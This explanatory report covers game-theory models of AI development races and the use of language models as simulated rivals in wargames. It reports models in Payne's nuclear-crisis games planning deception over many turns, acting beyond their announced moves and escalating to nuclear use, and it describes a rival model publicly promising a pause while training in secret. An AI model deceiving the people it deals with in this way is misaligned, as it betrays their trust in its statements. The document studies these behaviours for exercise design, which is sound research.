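If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s (the probability of avoiding disaster), the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), where e is how much less a team values a rival's safe win than its own. It prefers to let the leader win when s is at most Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to that level. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead runs a 10% risk of disaster, while one that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk.

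The formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 2.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 4 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 4 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 60% | 19% | 36% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 61% | 23% | 39% |

In each of these cases, more teams or more knowledge never makes the race safer, and usually makes it more dangerous. At other values, either can make it safer. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams that know everything have a 67% chance of disaster, compared with 78% if each knows only its own capability. An extra team can help when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to three lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat two rivals than one.

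When a facilitator rolls dice for hidden progress and tells each team only its own number, the exercise resembles the case in the middle row of the table. Announcing all the numbers could make the teams play less safely, even if they had the same goals.

### Two countries and two speeds

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a single choice that two countries make at the same time. Each picks either baseline development or accelerated development, which takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B.

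If both countries choose the same speed, each has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country reaches it first with probability x, which is below 50%. Both countries incur a cost c if either accelerates, whichever finishes first. The cost stands for misuse of AGI, loss of control over it, and conflict between great powers.

If the rival stays at baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from this but loses c. If the rival accelerates, the country loses c whatever it does, and accelerating raises its chance of being first from x to 0.5, which is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The country should therefore always accelerate if its rival does. If the rival stays at baseline, the country should do the same only if c is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B).

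Suppose A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. Accelerating is then worth 0.2 × 60 = 12 points before the cost. The table gives a country's average payoff for a cost of 8 and a cost of 20.

| What the country does | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back, c = 8 | 70 | 50 |
| Accelerates, c = 8 | 74 | 62 |
| Holds back, c = 20 | 70 | 38 |
| Accelerates, c = 20 | 62 | 50 |

With a cost of 8, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 62 points, although both would have had 70 if they had held back. With a cost of 20, the game becomes a coordination game, in which each country does best by matching its rival. Both holding back and both accelerating are stable, and the countries have to find a way to reach the better of the two outcomes.

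People who argue that "if we don't build it, they will" often assume a prisoner's dilemma, an assumption that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes. In RAND's model, whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether the shared danger outweighs the gain from accelerating.

Holding back takes trust even in the coordination game. A country should hold back only if it thinks the probability q that its rival will do the same is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. If the cost c is 20, the country has to be at least 60% sure of its rival (12/20). If c is 60, 20% is enough. If c is 8, the threshold is 150%, so no amount of trust would be enough.

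These results depend on the assumption that one accelerating country does as much damage as two. Abraham and colleagues note that a second might add to the risk. If each accelerating country added its own cost of 20, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 38 points by holding back and only 30 by joining in. It should then hold back whatever the rival does, so it would not need to trust the rival. The common argument that restraint is pointless once a rival is racing therefore depends on a second racer adding little danger.

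### Choosing again every round

Real governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round, AGI arrives with probability 1 − p and ends the game. Until then, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress: C per round if both hold back, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

If each country must pick one speed and keep it, holding back is stable when C − F is greater than ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c). With a cost of 8, the last bracket is 4. Holding back then needs to earn only one point more per round than accelerating alone if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each round, but 16 points more if the chance is 80%. An agreement that holds while AGI seems distant may therefore collapse as AGI gets closer, even if neither government's aims have changed.

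Countries that can react to each other have another way to sustain restraint. Under a "grim trigger", both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose ordinary returns are the same at either speed. The country that accelerates first gains an advantage worth 12 points only if AGI arrives before the other reacts, but it eventually loses 8 points either way. If the other country reacts after one round, accelerating first leaves it worse off on average as long as AGI has less than a two-thirds chance of arriving in that round.

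Slow detection weakens the threat. With a 30% chance of AGI each round, a cheat who stays hidden for three rounds has a 66% chance of reaching the end with the advantage, for an average gain of 7.9 points. A fourth hidden round raises the average gain to 9.1 points, which is more than the 8 points lost by cheating, so cheating becomes worthwhile. A designer can use this calculation to work out how quickly inspectors in a game must catch a cheat for a treaty to have any chance of holding.

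Cooperation also depends on whether players know when the game will end. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, nobody has a reason to cooperate in that round, because no punishment can follow. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before either, and so on back to the start. Many exercises have a published timetable, which may explain some of the treaty-breaking near the end. The race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) avoids this problem by lasting at least five rounds and then having a 20% chance of ending after each one. Facilitators can randomise the ending in a similar way by rolling a die.

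### What rivals can see of each other

In Stuart Armstrong's model, teams choose once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to judge how close the race is. If teams can respond to each other's choices, the same knowledge can help them cooperate.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of their top speed. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research. A company's profit grows at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. If the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead, the outcome depends on two cutoffs.

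| Rate of disaster | What the companies can sustain | Range if α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing or keeping pace with safety research | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace, but not constant racing | Above 1 |

If safety research moves at 0.9 of the companies' top speed instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The companies then give up less growth by keeping pace with safety research, so they can cooperate at much lower levels of danger.

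A leader that starts level with safety research can slow to the pace of that research while the follower works at full speed. Once the follower catches up, it slows down too. A rival that carries on during the three-month pause may therefore be exploiting the leader or catching up before joining the pause, and players can't tell which from the first three months alone.

Unreleased models make cooperation harder because they hide a company's progress. If progress stays hidden for L months, a company can secretly race and build a lead of L(1 − g) months of full-speed work, where g is its rival's pace as a fraction of full speed. With g = 0.5 and a six-month lag, the lead is three months. At intermediate levels of risk, the companies can sustain cooperation only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten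 the lag.

Faster detection of a rival's decisions doesn't always make companies more likely to stop racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can't restart once they stop, each unsure whether its rival is rational or would never stop. If they have little trust that the rival is rational, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster. Faster detection can then at first make stopping less likely, because each company would rather wait for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping at once becomes stable again.

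Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modelled technology races in which competitors don't fully know each other's capabilities and choose how much to invest in safety. Abraham and colleagues cite this work as an example of how changing what rivals know can promote cooperation. In an exercise, teams could play more recklessly if they learn who is ahead just before making a single secret decision. Letting them watch each other over several turns could instead make a treaty possible.

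### Sabotage and striking first

In Root's one-off game, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons", meaning destabilising weapons that come with an AGI breakthrough. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. The outlook improves only when Root includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, AI with the wrong goals, or the spread of AGI to others. These dangers could give the two countries a reason to cooperate on limiting the spread of AGI.

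Repeated play helps in one RAND model but does harm in the other. The threat of retaliation can discourage cheating when a cheat gains only a temporary advantage, but it does little when a player could gain a decisive weapon in a single round.

An invented example shows when a trailing country has reason to strike first. The country has a 20% chance of winning the race, which is worth 100 points. A successful strike would make the race even again, while a failed one would start a war worth −50. If losing the race is worth 0, waiting is worth 20 points on average, and the country should strike only if its chance of success is above 70%. If losing is worth −60 because the country fears for its survival, waiting is worth −28, and the threshold falls to about 31%.

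This fits what the facilitators of Intelligence Rising saw when the runner-up attacked. It also supports their idea that an agreement should guarantee every government's survival, since the guarantee would make losing less bad.

Supporters of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) want to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe the proposal as an analogue of nuclear mutually assured destruction. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* argues that states may decide not to pursue superintelligence if they expect cyberattacks on their data centres. Fudenberg and Koh note that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how such threats might sustain cooperation between the two countries.

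A threat only deters a leader who believes the rival would carry it out. Suppose a strike in the example has a 40% chance of success. A country that could live with losing wouldn't attack, so the leader can ignore its threats. Threats from a country that expects ruin are credible because it would attack, but it would also attack on a false alarm. If its spies wrongly report a final dash for AGI in 5% of years, there is a 23% chance of at least one false alarm within five years.

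Mazarr, who doubts that the threat is credible, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and find ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, regardless of who wins the race or how fast it goes. In the example, hardening the data centres until a strike has only a 25% chance of success would stop both kinds of country from attacking. But resilience is hard to combine with MAIM, because deterrence by sabotage works only while each side's data centres are vulnerable.

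### Several companies and a regulator

The models so far include at most a few identical teams and no regulator. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more companies, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects to lose more than it gains from AGI. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

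The effect of limiting computing resources depends on the number of companies. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few companies it can also make AGI safer, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety. A regulator who limits compute might therefore increase the danger in a market with two or three developers. A public project that puts safety first could help by encouraging private companies to be more careful.

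Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs, all of which suffer if any one causes a catastrophe. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of labs, and r is their monthly discount rate (0.25%). κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the market (0.075), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (0.5). For three labs, the threshold is about 8.3 percentage points. A regulator who sets one pace for everyone would accept the month for a cut of only 0.25 points, because no lab loses customers to a rival when all of them delay together.

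| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common-rule pace | 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All race, but must spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and three other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. It doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so Gan concludes that it won't slow the race. Audits might lead the labs to do more safety work, but in Gan's model the labs respond to the lower risk by racing harder.

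The 75% risk in Gan's model comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, and it can't show that real labs are racing. It is more useful for comparing policies, although those results also depend on the inputs. If the starting risk is 25%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

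The two models differ on whether rivals follow a lab that slows down. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should slow down too if one company's commitment is convincing. Gan finds that when one of N equal labs slows down slightly, the others follow only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab gets anyway. With two labs, the other always follows, but the prize must be more than three times that amount with three labs and more than 15 times with five. An exercise with only one rival may therefore make a unilateral pause look more effective than it would be with several.

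Gan also considers labs that publish every advance immediately. They all reach each stage together, so nobody can win by being faster, and they slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In Intelligence Rising, however, companies raced when all research was public. A published breakthrough could still earn a company more researchers, and one team could still finish first. Openness removes the reason to race only if it also removes the rewards for getting ahead. Gan also acknowledges that, in practice, labs publish late and keep some research secret.

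Competition can also increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The businesses generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little because others get part of the benefit. The model covers harms such as toxic output and misinformation, so it suits an exercise about products better than one about AGI.

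### What the models leave out

Many of the models treat the competitors as identical. In RAND's model, however, one country that worries little about acceleration is enough to start a race. Suppose the United States puts the loss from acceleration at 20 points and China puts it at 8. China accelerates whatever the United States does, so the United States has to accelerate too. By their own estimates, the United States ends up with 50 points and China with 62, although each would get 70 if both held back.

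The two countries could still make a deal, though the model doesn't include that option. China gains only four points by accelerating while the United States holds back (74 instead of 70), so an American offer worth five points, lasting only while inspectors confirm that China is holding back, would leave both countries better off. The careful United States succeeded this way in the AI Futures exercise. Players may find such offers even when a model leaves them out.

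Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments guide their companies. Suppose the US government sincerely promises restraint, but three US companies each have an 80% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all three comply is 51% (0.8³). With a cost of 20, China needs to be 60% sure of American restraint to hold back, so it should accelerate even if it trusts the US president completely. Disputes inside a company or ministry can break a promise in the same way.

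Payoffs are even harder to know. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the United States may care more about building frontier models and China more about spreading their use. If being first is worth only 20 points more to China than being second, accelerating gains it 4 points instead of 12, which is below even the lower cost of 8. China would then hold back if it were at least 50% sure that the United States would too. American officials who assume that China shares their priorities would wrongly expect it to see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma rather than a coordination game.

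A model with accurate payoffs may still fail to predict a rival's move, because people don't always choose what serves them best. The game theorists in Green's tests forecast real conflicts no better than untrained judges. Game theory models are most useful for finding the assumption on which a conclusion depends.

### Using a model to design and check an exercise

A designer can start with the payoffs and write the role brief from them. If second place is worth 40 points out of 100, the designer should explain why in the brief, perhaps because the loser can still buy access to the winner's AI. If acceleration carries a shared loss of 20 points, each side should have a reason to fear its own acceleration as well as its rival's. The designer can then calculate what a player who cared only about points would do, and change the brief if it forces a choice that the exercise is supposed to leave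 open.

Organisers could run half the sessions with a shared loss of 8 and half with a shared loss of 20, and have each team privately write down how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. The same calculation helps to interpret the results.

| Shared cost | Team's estimate that the rival will hold back | Team's choice | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Any | Accelerates | The payoffs are enough to explain it |
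| 8 | Any | Holds back | The players care about something besides points, such as safety |
| 20 | 40% | Accelerates | The players don't trust their rival |
| 20 | 80% | Accelerates | The players want to win for its own sake, or misunderstood the rules |

Only the first row follows from the payoffs alone, so it would be a mistake to report it as a discovery about rivals. Organisers can learn something about the players from the other rows. The check is easiest in a two-player game, such as RAND's Breakwater. In a larger game, the designer can apply it to one important decision, such as whether to deploy a risky system.

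It also works on an exercise that has already taken place. Suppose every team raced in a game that awarded 100 points for first place and none for second, with a shared cost of 10. With x = 0.3, accelerating was worth 20 points, so the scoring alone could have produced the race. If the organisers raise second place to 60 points, accelerating is worth only 8, and two teams that trust each other should hold back. The organisers can then run the game again to see whether the racing stops.

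## Language models playing the rivals

A language model playing a rival can respond to anything the players come up with, as a person would, whereas a formal model can choose only among the moves its designer wrote down. Organisers can also run the same game with a language model hundreds of times. However, the model's training affects how it plays China or OpenAI, so it is hard to tell whether a given move reflects the rival's likely behaviour or the model's own habits.

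### How a language model becomes a rival

Organisers start with a role prompt, which briefs the model on its role and tells it how to set out its answers. They can also supply documents about the actor, such as official plans or records of past decisions, either in the prompt or through further training.

A language model has no access to earlier turns unless the software running the game sends it a record, so the organisers also decide which parts of the game's history the rival can use. A person, a set of fixed rules, or a second language model must then determine what each move achieves.

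In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) built a detailed version of this for simulated nuclear crises. A turn of the three-month pause with the same structure might go as follows.

1. The software sends the rival's model its role, a record of the last five turns, and the news that the leader has announced a pause.
2. The model writes an assessment of the situation, including how far to trust the leader.
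3. It forecasts the leader's next move and states how confident it is.
4. It chooses a public statement and a private action, which don't have to match. It might promise to pause and keep training in secret.
5. The leader's player does the same without seeing these answers, and the judge works out the result.

Payne's models also received a list of their opponent's worst betrayals. The weight of each betrayal fell by about 15% a turn, so roughly half of it was left after four turns. In a game about AI, a designer could make breaking a treaty lose weight more slowly than poaching a researcher.

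Models can't overhear each other's secret plans, and they leave a complete record. Payne's 21 games produced about 780,000 words of reasoning. When prompted, a model always gives a reason for its move, but that reason may not be what led to the choice.

### An AI-run Russia

In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game to test whether an ordinary chatbot could play a convincing adversary (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). Fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries played the alliance, and "ChatGPT 4.0" played Russia. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. A gamemaster checked the model's moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them.

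The prompt gave each Russian institution a numerical weight, with the highest for Putin's regime. It also penalised escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. The attachés then split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument.

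The attachés and four outside experts on Russia recognised much of this behaviour. They mainly complained that the model was too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate gesture, and it raised the pressure in small steps whatever NATO did.

The weights may explain some of this. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. Suppose the ministry scores a sharp military response 8 out of 10 and every other institution scores it 3, while all of them score a measured response 5. If the ministry has a weight of 0.2 out of 1, the sharp response scores 4.0 overall. Raising the weight to 0.3 lifts that to 4.5, which is still below the measured response's 5. Assuming the model did the sums as instructed, it would choose the sharp response only if it gave the ministry a weight above 0.4.

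Wolfe also suggests that the caution may have come from the prompt, which described Russia as a set of institutions and included no profile of Putin's personal style. Another possible explanation is that chatbots tend to give reasoned, consensus-style answers. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. Rerunning the game without the escalation penalty would have shown how much of the caution came from the penalty.

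The model also made factual errors. It justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" with a maritime convention that, as the Latvian attaché pointed out, doesn't provide for one. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. In an exercise about AI, the equivalent error would be a rival training its next model on chips it doesn't own. Organisers can prevent that by having software track resources and reject impossible moves.

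No human team played Russia for comparison. Human players might also have been too sensible, or might have made more mistakes, so the experts' verdict can't show whether the model played Russia better or worse than the usual human team would have.

### Red Kraken

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, built a more specialised rival, an agent called Red Kraken that played the Chinese government. CSIS trained it on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations, and a second agent helped it predict American moves. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game on 21 July 2026 in which members of two US House of Representatives committees played the US government against the agent during a crisis over Taiwan.

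Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as logistics software. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent. Red Kraken first concentrated on West Coast ports, causing three to five days of disruption. It then attacked the ports again, along with the software and IT services that connect shippers. In the third move it attacked undefended AI-enabled logistics software, corrupting the data that people use to route cargo.

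CSIS concludes that the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but the rules gave any attacker a reason to play this way. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the Americans put three on each of the ten targets. An attacker needs six tokens to win a target, so it should concentrate on five. If the Americans instead put five tokens on each of six targets and leave four undefended, the attacker can win those four with three tokens each and still have enough to win two of the others.

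An agent with no knowledge of China could work this out. CSIS could test what the Chinese doctrine added by replaying the same American moves against an agent without it. If that agent also started with the ports and moved on to logistics software, the token rules would be enough to explain those choices.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

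| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, which the game's random accidents then escalated.

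*Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post drafted with help from chatbots, objects that the models were just following the rules of a zero-sum game. Payne's appendices support much of the objection. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. A big enough lead in territory won the game, and the victory conditions didn't take deaths into account. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after someone used a nuclear weapon, so a small nuclear strike made later threats more valuable. In one scenario, the models were also told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

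The rules can't explain everything, because models with the same rules played very differently. In one scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and did no more than hint at nuclear use, while a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities. The models also saw only verbal descriptions of their options, not the numbers behind them. But they did see how much territory they had gained or lost, so they could tell what kinds of moves worked.

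The three experiments used different models and scenarios, so comparing them can't isolate a cause. But in all three, the rival's behaviour was consistent with the scoring.

| Experiment | What the rules or prompt encouraged | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe | Avoiding escalation | Applied steady pressure and never threatened nuclear war |
| CSIS | Outnumbering the defender on particular targets | Concentrated its attacks and moved to undefended targets |
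| Payne | Escalating further than the opponent | Used nuclear weapons in nearly every game |

The designer of a game about AI should therefore check what the scoring alone would produce before treating a model's behaviour as a finding.

Deadlines also affected how far GPT-5.2 escalated. It typically went no further than nuclear posturing in games without a deadline, but as far as threatening cities in games with one. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different stories, which may have contributed. An organiser who uses this kind of model as a rival developer should still run some games without announcing the last turn, in case the deadline alone causes a final dash for AGI.

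### What has changed since 2024

An earlier comparison gave language models a reputation for being more warlike than people. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had national security experts and players simulated by language models respond to the same crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, their responses depended heavily on how the scenario was framed, and they couldn't represent meaningful differences in character.

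The language models in Payne's games described each opponent differently and used those descriptions in their forecasts. They could also plan a deception over many turns. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, after its opponents had come to rely on its announcements, it went further than it had announced in most cases.

GPT-5.2's response to deadlines showed that framing still matters a great deal. Payne had no human comparison group, so these games can't show whether the gap between models and experts has narrowed. Newer models have already replaced all three that Payne tested, and they may behave differently again.

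Panda and Reddie suggest that models might escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats and displays of resolve than about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private. A model that plays an AI developer may have a similar problem. It can learn from product launches, interviews and critics' complaints, but companies rarely publish records of meetings in which someone argued for a delay.

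### Models playing AI companies

A few projects have applied the method to AI development. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies with invented names. In each of 40 monthly rounds, a language model acting as a company's strategy team divides the company's budget between research, safety and product work. Models also play the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules govern customers and the media. In one run, a serious incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points in a single round.

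The software separates public information from what only one company knows, and hides the companies' true capabilities from all the players. This would suit any exercise with hidden progress, since the model playing a rival can't accidentally use a number that isn't in its prompt.

Dave and colleagues also ran their simulation of whether keeping test questions secret would make AI benchmarks a better guide to customers' satisfaction with simple rules making the companies' decisions. The effect went in the same direction in both versions on 12 of 13 benchmarks, so a quirk of the language models probably didn't cause the result. But both versions used the same scoring, so an error in it would have affected both. In a smaller comparison about evaluators' conflicts of interest, the two versions showed opposite effects on market concentration. An organiser who got a result like that would need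 evidence that the language model's decisions were more realistic.

Another simulation uses real companies, each played by its own model. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. In each one-year turn, a company can take up to two actions, such as buying compute, lobbying its government or weakening a competitor, and panels of three language models judge the results. In dozens of three-year test runs, the world scored higher on prosperity when the companies sent each other messages. The DeepSeek player kept becoming more transparent and democratic, which went against the values in its brief.

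Part of that cooperation came from the game's rules. The companies couldn't lie about their actions, and their scores included a mark for good behaviour. Giving that mark more weight made the players more honest and more restrained in acquiring compute, while giving it less made them concentrate on resources. A version with secret projects and no marks for good behaviour would be a harder test of whether these rivals cooperate.

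Sentinel, a group that prepares for global catastrophes, uses language models to run wargames. *Scaling Wargaming for Global Catastrophic Risks with AI* describes its tool, grim, which runs on the messaging app Telegram. People play as themselves and type what they want to do. One model, the "forecaster", lists possible outcomes with a weight for each, and the software picks one at random. Another, the "game master", turns the result into a story. Sentinel hopes to run 5 to 100 times as many serious wargames this way. The paper only proposes expert agents for important actors as a next step, so a rival developer in grim would do whatever the forecaster and game master predicted.

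### How models compare with people in a race

*Humans Are More Diverse* makes the most direct comparison with human players. It put seven models into the two-company race that people had played online. The table gives the average share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
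| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

An organiser could make the race look safe or dangerous just by choosing the model. GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but similar averages can hide big differences in play. The researchers grouped similar sequences of play and found 11 common patterns. People used all 11, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two. Opus 5 chose unsafe development almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

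This sameness makes hundreds of runs less informative. If the similarity between games is 0.3, 500 games by one model provide about as much information about rivals in general as three independent games, after the correction for repeated play by the same group. Using several models helps, though they may share habits because they learned from much of the same text.

The differences between companies' models probably come partly from how developers train them to behave. Developers commonly reward answers that human raters find helpful, harmless and honest. Payne suspects that this training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines, but can't prove it from outside OpenAI. A model trained this way might keep a treaty that a real company would break. The Gemini results show that not every model errs on the side of caution.

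### When the wording decides

Role prompts can have a much stronger effect than the designer intends. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, changing a model's persona from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' attitudes to risk, measured before play, had almost no relation to how they played. So if a designer describes a chief executive as "bold", the model may treat the description as an instruction to take risks.

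Longer descriptions of an actor don't necessarily improve a model's answers. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) asked models which groups would gain or lose from real AI policies. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, weighting gains and losses equally. The score of one model, DeepSeek-V3, fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when the prompt included rich profiles of the groups' activities and interests. Adding 16 examples of past policies with known effects raised it to 0.72. For a rival developer, a short brief with several past decisions may therefore work better than a long character sketch.

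The list of available actions can also influence what a simulated rival does. Le and colleagues replayed 121 proposals that models had accepted from simulated partners. The recipients took the suggested action 5.8% of the time without the proposal, 35.5% with the partner's full argument, and 40.5% when the prompt merely named the action as an option. Two simulated governments may therefore sign a treaty because the prompt mentioned treaties.

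All three language models that Le and colleagues tested predicted better when one prompt covered every group at once than when each group had its own agent. Letting the agents read each other's answers barely helped. Green had found the opposite with people. The tasks were different, since Green's players predicted decisions, and the three models are old. But organisers can't assume that role-play will improve a language model's forecasts just because it improved people's.

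Some models can also recite the rules without being able to follow the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Larger models may do much better, but organisers should check, because a model playing a rival can lose track of who is ahead and still produce a convincing speech about why it needs to catch up.

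### A company's model as its own chief executive

When Claude plays Anthropic's chief executive, it might stick to the company's published principles under financial pressure that would make real executives bend them, because Anthropic trained it to behave in ways the company approves of. Claude still seems a natural choice for the role, since it has probably read a great deal about Anthropic. When it plays OpenAI, it may have little to go on except OpenAI's public image and what critics have written.

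Organisers can check whether a model's play reflects its assigned company or its own habits by having every model play every company. Four models and four companies make 16 pairings. If Claude plays all four companies in much the same way, the results mostly reflect Claude. If all four models play Anthropic alike, the brief and the public record are probably shaping their play as intended.

Payne's games suggest that the first result is a real danger. The brief for President Alpha described a cautious, deliberative leader, while the brief for Premier Beta described an unpredictable one fond of dramatic gestures. Each model played both leaders, and its own style remained recognisable in either role. Payne takes this as a sign that the models weren't just re-enacting the Cold War, but it is a problem for an organiser who needs a model to play Beta as briefed.

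### Testing a model before it plays

Organisers can start by replaying decisions that the real actor has already made. They give the model only the information the actor had at the time, turn off its internet access, and check whether its choice matches the actor's. The decisions have to come after the model's training data ends, or the model may just repeat an outcome from that data. Le and colleagues report that one version of their system scored 0.96 out of 1 at predicting whether bills would pass, but 64% of the bills came before the system's models were trained. *Frontier Autolab* (2026), which takes simulated firms through fifty years of technological change, calls this problem "temporal leakage" in its full title.

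This rule makes the newest models the hardest to test. If a model's training data ends in June 2026, an organiser in December has only six months of decisions to test it with. An older model can be tested on more decisions but may be a weaker player.

The model should also have to beat a simple rule. In the bill test, guessing based on whether a bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86, while a model that read only the bill's text scored 0.80. For a rival developer, the rule might be that it does whatever it did last time. If that rule got 17 of 30 past decisions right and the model got 19, the organisers would have little reason to prefer the model's choices, however persuasive its explanations were.

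If the organisers want probabilities, they need to do more than count right answers. They can run each decision many times, use the share of runs as the forecast, and calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. Suppose a developer really carries on in 70% of cases when a competitor pauses. A model that carries on in every run scores 0.30 (0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1²), while one that carries on in 70% of runs scores 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). The first model is right about the most likely outcome, but it would make the developer's response seem far too certain in an exercise.

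Next, the organisers should vary the prompt, for example by paraphrasing it, reordering the options, renaming the actions, or replacing the company with an invented one. Suppose that increasing the leader's advantage from one month to six makes the rival 10 percentage points more likely to attempt a theft, while a paraphrase with the same facts makes it 30 points more likely. The model is then responding more to the prompt's wording than to the race, and its results shouldn't inform a decision about pausing.

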